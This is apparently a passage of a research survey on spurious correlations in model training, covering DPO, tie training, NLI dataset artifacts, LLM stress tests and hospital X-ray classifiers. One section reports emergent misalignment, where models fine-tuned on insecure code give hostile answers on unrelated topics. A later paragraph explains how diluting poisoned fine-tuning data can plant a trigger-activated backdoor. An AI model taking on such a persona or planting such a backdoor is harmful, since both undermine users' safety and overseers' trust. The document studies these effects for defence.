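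Accuracy fell most in supervised fine-tuning on data where the answer was usually "no answer" or came late in the document. However, supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data to DPO's one, with a learning rate almost seven times as high. The DPO models may have lost less accuracy simply because training changed them less.

### Why preference training can keep a spurious feature

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proved that DPO can leave weight on spurious features even with unlimited data and preferences that depend only on quality. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

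- Changing a spurious feature while holding the core features fixed never changes which answer people prefer.
- The model is log-linear, meaning that an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt.
- The score differences between answers stay small, so a straight line can approximate the logistic curve in the loss.
- No feature difference is an exact linear combination of the others.

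Let $\Delta$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let $\tilde\theta$ be the change in the model's weights during training. DPO minimises the average of $-\ln\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Under the straight-line approximation, the minimum satisfies

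$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top].$$

The spurious part of $\tilde\theta$ is generally nonzero if preferred answers have more of the spurious feature on average, or if spurious differences correlate with core ones. Both are properties of the training distribution, so collecting more pairs from it does not change the solution.

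An example with two features shows where the spurious weight comes from. Suppose the better answer always wins, and its lead in quality is 0.5 in half of the pairs and 1.5 in the other half. In 80% of pairs, whatever the lead, the better answer is also the longer one. Length counts as +1 if the preferred answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. In units of $2/\beta$, the equations are

$$1.25\,w_{quality}+0.6\,w_{length}=1, \qquad 0.6\,w_{quality}+w_{length}=0.6,$$

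which give a weight of 0.72 for quality and 0.17 for length. The approximate loss is lowest when every pair has the same score difference. Quality alone would give the close pairs too small a difference, and length usually makes up part of the shortfall. If every lead were equal to 1, the weight on length would be zero. With the weights above, a shorter answer that is better by less than about 0.23 loses to a longer one.

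The theorem assumes that score differences are small. This is reasonable early in training, but at the minimum the differences are still small only if the features hardly predict people's preferences. In the example, the average difference is about 1.6, too large for the straight-line approximation to be accurate.

The result also depends on how people choose between answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, from which DPO derives, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in quality. If people chose exactly this way, the exact DPO loss would be lowest with no weight on length, however strongly length and quality were correlated. Real preferences may not follow this model, so the theorem still identifies a plausible way for spurious weight to persist.

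The way people produce preference data can make the preferred and rejected answers differ in spurious features. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines data in which one model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. The trained model became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its own performance did not improve as much, which suggests that it had learned systematic differences between the two models' writing.

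### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and choosing the "winner" of each at random. A tie has no core difference, and the random labels cancel its spurious difference on average, so it adds nothing to $\mu$. It adds only to the spurious part of $\Sigma$ and acts there as a penalty on spurious weights. With one tie for every ordinary pair in the example, the weight on length falls from 0.17 to 0.07, and the weight on quality rises from 0.72 to 0.77. By contrast, an ordinary penalty on all the weights can increase reliance on a spurious feature, as Bombari and Mondelli showed for regression.

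Training on tied answers doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious features in advance, as long as the answers differ in them. But someone has to judge that the answers are equally good. If the judge favors long answers, a long answer may tie with a better short one, and training on that tie will teach the model the same bias.

The main test with a language model used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose between two hotels. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities, but in training it was also almost perfectly correlated with irrelevant details such as the street number. The researchers then tested the model with the correlation kept, removed or reversed. In the conditions that included ties, ties made up 30% of the training data.

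| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two sets of ties were equally large, so the higher score in the last row cannot come from the amount of data.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers explains why ties differ in value. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derived how much a single tie changes reliance in a log-linear model. Let $m$ be the score difference that the trained model gives to the two tied answers and $d$ the difference in their spurious features. The gradient of the tie's loss with respect to the spurious weights is

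$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d.$$

A tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally. Some ties even increase the model's reliance on the shortcut, because the ordinary pairs constrain how the weights can move in response.

One selection rule that takes little compute is to keep the ties on which the model has the strongest preference. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy with the correlation reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, safe answers contained more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. Test accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

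*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie by preferring the response with less of the style that ordinary pairs favour, instead of choosing at random. It weights these ties so that the average difference in style between preferred and rejected responses is zero at the start of training. This removes the initial push towards the style, but requires knowing which style to oppose.

The evidence for tie training so far comes from small models and planted correlations. In the hotel and emoji experiments with selected ties, a program made the ties by changing only the irrelevant details or removing the emojis, but natural answers can rarely be edited this cleanly.

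### Broad misbehaviour as a shortcut

A spurious feature can also be implicit, such as the attitude behind a set of answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain it as a shortcut. In their account, the instructions used to create the data gave every example both a task (writing vulnerable code) and a malicious persona. Because the data doesn't separate the two, the model also learns the persona and carries it over to other topics.

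Their method, GRASP, looks for this hidden factor in the weights. It first fine-tunes the model with LoRA in the usual way. The singular value decomposition splits each weight update into simple patterns, each with one input direction $v$ and one output direction $u$, and GRASP records the largest. It then discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again, subtracting from every gradient $g$ the part that lies along the recorded pattern:

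$$g \;\leftarrow\; g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

Whatever the pretrained model already represents along that pattern stays in place; training just cannot add to it.

The largest pattern matches the hidden factor if the factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task is varied enough to spread over many directions, and the factor's average gradient is much larger than the task's. Let $R$ be the ratio of the factor's average gradient to the task's, and $r_T$ the number of task directions. For a large dataset, the match (1 if perfect) is at least about $1-2/(R\sqrt{r_T})$, which is 0.9 when $R=5$ and $r_T=16$.

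| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Ordinary LoRA | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32-billion-parameter model | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | Vulnerable code on the task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5 billion | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| | Adherence to the training style, out of 5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial advice, 1.5 billion | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |
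| | Substance of financial advice, out of 5 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. With those included, the first figure would be 59.1% instead of 4.0%, so most of the answers scored as misaligned in the raw data were incoherent. In the financial experiment, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. The model's advice also scored better before fine-tuning, at 1.69, so GRASP only reduced the damage.

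Deleting the same direction from the medical model's internal states while it answered reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but adherence fell to 1.18 and the model refused much more often. This supports blocking new reliance on a factor rather than erasing the factor.

These results are good evidence that a single direction carries much of the unwanted behaviour, but weaker evidence that this direction is a shortcut. For the shortcut claim, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues rely on an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, where the same kind of insecure code caused no broad misalignment when it had an educational purpose. But secretly giving a user vulnerable code is itself harmful, so malice may be the most natural explanation of the original examples rather than an accidental correlate of the task. For bad medical advice, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues concede that the task and the misalignment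 "cannot be cleanly separated".

A broad rule, such as giving harmful answers, may also be easier for a model to learn than one limited to code. GRASP would reduce misalignment in that case too, provided the broad rule produced the largest pattern in the update. The financial experiment fits the shortcut account better because the researchers chose the political skew, and financial advice does not require one.

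Another set of experiments suggests that emergent misalignment and ordinary planted correlations respond differently to further training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to have one problem or the other, then trained them on answers the models had generated themselves. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of 160 runs. Reliance on the planted correlation fell in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance. This is only indirect evidence against the shortcut account, because the two problems also differed in their tasks and in how the researchers measured them.

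If GRASP's assumptions fail, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the method still blocks the largest pattern in the update, which could be part of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it.

### Which added data helps

Africa and Mani planted a correlation between the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews and moderately high ratings. Their further training probably had no consistent effect because a model that relies on the word will also rely on it when labeling new reviews. Paraphrasing can also leave the correlation in place. In one test by Mateos Salles and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of planted tokens from 50.1% to 18.8%. However, names often survived paraphrasing. When "Amazon" marked one class, about 80% of the planted tokens remained and manipulation succeeded 85% of the time.

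More data of the same kind does not help. When Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on ordinary preference pairs, its accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs.

Adding examples that separate the two features can help. In the feature-strength experiments, the researchers added a third combination to the training data, such as English code labelled as code. The classifier then handled the fourth combination, Spanish prose, correctly in 69% of the contests, but it usually failed when the shortcut was much stronger than the intended feature. When the researchers added smaller numbers of counterexamples, their number mattered more than their share of the data. A possible reason is that, in the max-margin theory, each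 counterexample imposes a requirement that does not weaken as the majority grows.

*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that, in small models, adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, even when the poisoned data has little effect alone. A simple example shows how this could happen. If 100 training texts all contain a trigger phrase and all show an unwanted behaviour, the phrase doesn't distinguish any text from another. Adding 100 well-behaved texts without the phrase makes it a perfect predictor of the behaviour. If the added texts do contain the phrase, it no longer always occurs with the behaviour.

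## Audits of language datasets and stress tests of language models

Researchers planted the spurious feature themselves in the fine-tuning experiments, but in an existing dataset they have to find it. An *audit* is a search of the data for surface features that predict the labels. A *stress test* checks whether a trained model uses such a feature, usually by testing the model on cases where the feature points to the wrong answer. An audit alone is not enough, because a feature can predict the labels well without influencing the model, as Ravuru and Srivastava found for one of their ten patterns in MultiNLI.

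Much of this work concerns natural language inference, the task of labeling how two sentences relate. The first sentence is the *premise* and the second is the *hypothesis*. The labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

The hypothesis "A man is asleep" could have any of the three labels, depending on the premise. The simplest audit therefore hides the premise and trains a model on the hypotheses alone. Román Jaimes (2025) did this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, using ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, and SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions. The model was right 89.4% of the time with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Gururangan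 and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues had published similar results in 2018.

The clues are called *annotation artifacts* because they come from the way people wrote the examples. An easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and in SNLI the words "nobody is" occur 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. Another is to say that the people in the picture are doing something else, and 86% of the hypotheses with "is sleeping" are contradictions. Annotators often wrote entailed sentences by generalising, turning a dog in a field into an animal outside. For neutral sentences, they added a purpose that the caption didn't mention, such as practising for a competition.

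Román Jaimes argues that the hypothesis-only score of 61.6% should replace 33.3% as the baseline for SNLI, and that any accuracy between the two probably comes from spurious correlations. The new baseline is sensible, but the second claim is too strong, because a model that sees both sentences may get the same examples right by comparing them. The hypothesis-only score measures how much of a test a classifier can solve without doing the task, and a stronger classifier might find more clues.

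### A test for single words

To find the words responsible for a shortcut, researchers need a measure that combines how strongly a word predicts a label with how often it occurs. Words that occur only once rank highest if predictive strength is the only criterion. Giving frequency too much weight makes "in the" the top word pair for contradiction in SNLI, although only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions.

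Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard significance test instead. Let $n$ be the number of times a word occurs, $\hat p$ the share of those occurrences with a given label, and $p_0$ the share expected if the word carried no information. Then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

SNLI has three equally common labels, so $p_0 = 1/3$. For a word that occurs 400 times, 45% of them in contradictions,

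$$z = \frac{0.45-0.333}{\sqrt{0.333\times 0.667/400}} = \frac{0.1167}{0.0236} \approx 4.95.$$

This would be overwhelming evidence for a word chosen in advance. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and some will have lopsided counts by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the required $z$ to about 4.96. The word in the example, with 180 contradictions compared with the 133 expected by chance, is one contradiction short of the cut-off.

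The test is closely related to how a classifier learns. In the classifier that counts tokens, the first gradient step changes the weight from a word to a label in proportion to the excess of their co-occurrences over the number expected by chance. That excess is 47 here, and $z$ is the excess divided by its standard deviation. Even if its label share is only slightly uneven, a very common word can therefore have a high $z$ and a large weight change. A share of 35.7% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times. In SNLI, the words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which nobody would pick out by reading examples.

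Artifacts are less common in some datasets. *CKBP v2* (2023) applied the same test to a collection of commonsense statements and flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove artifacts. Gardner and colleagues model a biased annotator as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels, but rejects those that pair a certain word with the second label with probability $r$. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the first label is then

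$$\frac{1}{2-r},$$

whatever the size of the dataset. With $r = 0.2$ it is 55.6%. The expected $z$ is about 1.1 after 100 occurrences of the word and 11 after 10,000, so a larger dataset has more detectable artifacts, although its bias is the same. Hiring more annotators helps only if their habits differ.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether trained models learn these associations by giving them single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the average probability a model gave that label on the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher on its high-$z$ words than on its low-$z$ words, and the difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For entailment in RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only 2.2 points, but the researchers used a different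 model for that dataset. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and favourable film reviews, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in an unfavourable review. This makes sense for a test of language understanding, but the word is useful evidence for someone who only wants to sort reviews.

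### Automated searches for longer patterns

Tests of single words miss patterns such as a hypothesis that is unusually long or repeats most of the premise. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, has a language model read training examples with the labels hidden and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. UNMASK then runs the programs on 5,000 labelled examples and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in each of two separate parts of this sample.

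Before editing any sentences, the researchers test the classifier on examples that contain the pattern but don't have its usual label. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often on these than on examples without the pattern, they include the pattern in the editing test. Of 100 accepted edits that were checked, 94 had kept the correct label.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments marked as toxic or not, the ten words most strongly associated with a label were all insults, but UNMASK also found longer patterns involving six of the eight demographic groups named in the dataset's annotations. In a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with preferred answers to safety questions, with an odds ratio of 161. This association may not be an artifact, since refusing is often the right response to such questions, and Ravuru and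 Srivastava did not test whether any model relied on it.

On two sets of film reviews, the patterns were words with average odds ratios of about 5, but removing them barely changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 words that occurred often enough to test had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that sentiment words express what the task measures. The edits also had to preserve each review's meaning, so other words presumably conveyed the same opinion. The result therefore shows only that BERT did not depend on those particular words, and it could still have relied on sentiment words in general.

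### HANS and word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, the best-known stress test for natural language inference. They suspected that models treat a hypothesis as entailed whenever its words come from the premise, and defined three versions of this shortcut. HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, and the shortcut predicts the correct label for half of the pairs.

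| Shortcut: the premise entails | Example where it fails | MultiNLI examples for | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor"; "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken stretch of it | "The doctor near the actor danced"; "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran"; "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

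The counts in each row include those in the rows below. A model may not learn much about overlap even from the 261 counterexamples. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can classify these correctly by using negation as a second shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI. All four did well on MultiNLI's ordinary test set. On HANS, they were almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer, but most of their accuracies were below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, so confusion about the sentences alone cannot explain such low scores. BERT had learned some exceptions to the shortcut. It was right 49% of the time about clauses that begin with "if", but 0% of the time when the second sentence only swapped the first one's subject and object.

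One of the four models ignores word order, so it could not have done better on such swaps. BERT does well on tests of grammatical agreement, so it can represent the difference, and McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute much of the failure to the training data. Pretraining also matters. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same MultiNLI data, BERT scored about 52% on HANS overall, close to the 50% a model would score by always answering "entailment", while RoBERTa scored 74.5%.

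### Large models and added phrases

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave similar tests to eight chat models without further training. Their Shortcut Suite combines the three parts of HANS with altered MultiNLI examples. One alteration adds a truism with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. Another adds "red is red" five times, and a third rewrites the premise in biblical English. None of the alterations changes the correct label.

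GPT-4 did far better on HANS than BERT had. Its accuracy was 73.5% to 100%, depending on the type of case, where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, and about 96% where it gave the right one. The truisms lowered its accuracy more, from 85.6% to 54.3%. GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often after these additions, as it would if it relied on negation words. But people rarely write sentences like these, so their strangeness may explain part of the drop. In film reviews, where the same additions leave the opinion clear, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 90.2%.

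A single score can also be misleading. When the prompt included three worked examples, ChatGLM3-6B was right on every HANS case labelled entailment and wrong on every other case. Complete reliance on the shortcut would produce this result, but so would giving the same answer to almost every example. The second explanation is plausible because the model's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples was 35.6%, little better than guessing.

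### Sentence structure in place of subject area

A shortcut can also involve grammar instead of particular words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a place's country, had its own sequence of parts of speech. The wording was otherwise neutral, along the lines of "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y".

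They then put the same facts into other sentences. These are the shares of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models:

| Test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same structure, key words replaced by opposites | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Same structure, random words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Structure from another subject area | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

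The models still gave the stored answer when the sentence denied the association, but often failed when it stated the association in a sentence structure from another area. If they had only memorised which names go together, the structure should not have mattered. Structure alone was not enough either, since random words in the right order rarely produced the answer.

The evidence from models in general use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested several of them with templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks. In a sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on reworded templates within a subject area and 0.36 on those outside it. But they classed a template as within the area if the model had answered its original wording correctly, and as outside if it had not. A model will tend to do better on rewordings of questions it got right, whatever the reason, so some gap was bound to appear.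 They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on FlanV2. Changes in structure also affected refusals of harmful requests.

### Overlap in embeddings

Search engines and other systems often compare texts by their *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers taken from a model's internal states. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether the distance between embeddings reflects meaning or shared words. Each test has three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. For "a black cat on a red chair", the distractor might be "a red cat on a black chair". A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

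The Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models failed at every depth, most often in the middle layers. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the later layers. Embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but performed poorly when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

The preference for shared words also affects automatic grading. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that reused a document's words without summarising it. BERTScore, which rates summaries by comparing embeddings, scored such a text at least as highly as the genuine summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which relies on the probability a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%. These results concern similarity scores, and a model that gives two sentences similar embeddings may still distinguish them when it answers a question.

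### Shortcuts or memorised tests

Many models keep much of their accuracy on MultiNLI after researchers delete words that a person would need to do the task. The models may be using the remaining artifacts, but a large language model may also have been trained on web pages that contain the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, using eight language models and several smaller fine-tuned ones.

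The researchers measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model retains after words are deleted. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a task with three labels, the model retains (70 − 33.3)/(90 − 33.3), or 65%. Deleting words also biases many models towards one answer, which can hide their remaining ability to do the task. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI examples. When a model's scores for each answer were available, the researchers therefore subtracted each answer's average score before picking the highest. This raised DeepSeek's retention from 22% to 49%.

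When nouns were removed, the models that answered directly retained 36–72% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, where annotators wrote hypotheses intended to fool strong models. A simple hypothesis-only classifier scored 54.3% on MultiNLI and 42–43% on ANLI, so the difference in retention fits the shortcut explanation.

Exposure to the text did not predict retention. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a collection closely related to the OLMo models' public pre-training data and found 21% of MultiNLI's premises and more than 70% of those in the first two parts of ANLI. They compared examples whose premises appeared there with examples whose premises didn't. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction; chance alone would produce about four. The search could not detect paraphrased copies, and it found too few complete hypotheses to test whether models had memorised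 whole examples.

#### Newly written examples

The most direct evidence comes from 368 new examples. Their premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so none of the models could have seen them. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. The researchers kept only examples where human volunteers agreed with the intended label.

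| Share of advantage retained | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: cues avoided | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |

All eight models retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the other examples when nouns were deleted, which left words such as "not", "no" and "never" in place. The order reversed in all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs, which removed those words. Memorisation cannot explain this pattern. A general difference in difficulty doesn't explain it well either, because the same examples were more robust to only one of the deletions.

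The two sets differ in other ways. For instance, the hypotheses without cues were longer, and a single volunteer labelled most of the examples. The new examples also do not show where the models learned the cues. MultiNLI's training set is public, so a model may have learned them there without memorising any test question.

The evidence from the old MultiNLI examples is less consistent. When nouns were removed, Qwen and the two OLMo models lost less accuracy on examples that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others. GPT-4o lost more on the examples the classifier could solve, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis cannot rule out that the commercially hosted models had memorised parts of MultiNLI.

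A model can perform well with text missing without relying on a shortcut. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, models retained 64–89% of their advantage without the evidence passage. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the models were probably using medical knowledge from their training.

### Whether scale has reduced reliance

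In 2024 many researchers thought that larger models were, if anything, more prone to shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompted models, cites several studies that support this view. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including any spurious pattern in them.

Yuan and colleagues reported the same trend for LLaMA 2, but their figures support it only for one kind of prompt. These are average accuracies over the three parts of HANS, for cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

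| Prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37% | 16% | 43% |
| With three worked examples | 56% | 24% | 3% |
| Question only, with reasoning before the answer | 41% | 58% | 47% |
| With worked examples and reasoning | 38% | 40% | 53% |

With worked examples and no reasoning, accuracy fell sharply as model size increased. With only the question, the mid-sized model did worst when it answered directly and best when it reasoned first. Accuracy rose steadily with size only when the models were given worked examples and reasoned before answering.

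Shortcuts in a test can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes, because similar scores do not mean that the models reason equally well. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models on questions about what other people believe. On a dataset with shortcuts, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 96.4% after supervised fine-tuning and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 95.8%.

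OLMo 3 7B and 32B provide the cleanest recent comparison of model sizes because both trained on the same data. With nouns removed, the 7B model retained 68% of its advantage on MultiNLI and 14% on ANLI, while the 32B model retained 70% and 19%. The larger model was 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI examples, so scale improved task performance but hardly changed how much the model could get from the cues. On the new examples without cues, all eight language models scored between 93% and 98% when the text was intact. They can therefore draw the inferences without cues, but still use cues when the text is damaged.

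Scale alone has not reduced reliance in the newest models tested, at least up to 32 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering may reduce it more. Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned first, retained 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, while every other model retained clearly more on MultiNLI. But this result comes from one model and 400 examples per task. On the new examples without nouns, Grok 4.7 behaved more like the others, retaining 50% in the MultiNLI style and 42% where the writers had avoided the cues.

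## Failures in systems in use: hospital image classifiers and released chat models

Studies of hospital images and released chat models have found that shortcuts cause errors on ordinary inputs, not only on the unusual sentences often used in stress tests. These errors occur even when nobody has planted a correlation in the training data. Most of the medical evidence comes from research models trained on clinical archives rather than products that doctors relied on.

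### Networks that recognise the hospital

If some hospitals have more pneumonia than others, a network trained to detect pneumonia can lower its loss by recognising where an X-ray comes from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new patients from both sources and from a hospital system in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

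The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | AUC at NIH | At Mount Sinai | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
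| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The large gain to 0.931 from pooling the data comes mostly from comparisons between hospitals. Within each hospital, the pooled network was about as good as the network trained there alone. In roughly three quarters of the possible pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without in the combined test set, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

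Pooling did not make the network worse elsewhere. Its AUC in Indiana was the highest of the three. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, however, so this figure is imprecise. In this case, the shortcut mainly inflated the score a developer would see before deployment.

A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal marker in the picture to distinguish left from right, and its style differs between hospitals, but the network could identify the source without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

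The problem also occurs in data from a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

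These results show that networks can recognise the hospital, but not that a pneumonia network uses this ability. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues varied how often hospital and disease occurred together. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

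| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | At NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the networks scored on new patients from the same sources, but their AUC in Indiana was highest when the hospitals' pneumonia rates were equal. The Indiana figures are too imprecise to establish each drop separately. But the pattern is the same whichever hospital had more cases, so this is good evidence from clinical data that unequal counts increase reliance on a spurious feature.

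### COVID-19 networks and the sources of their images

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks on data in which all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical network of this kind, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It did very well on new images from these collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

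The researchers expected the Spanish data to be safer for training because the positive and negative images came from one region. But a network trained on those data had the same problem in reverse, performing well on new Spanish images and poorly on the first dataset. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years.

Simpler models had the same gap, which suggests that model complexity did not cause it. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of "positive" cannot explain it. Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the architecture had little effect, whereas changing the data had a large one.

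To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues first made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left–right markers, arrows or the edges of the image. The researchers then edited images, in one case swapping the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of the same size had as large an effect. This is strong evidence that the markers influenced the network's output on these two images, but one pair is not enough to tell how often this happens.

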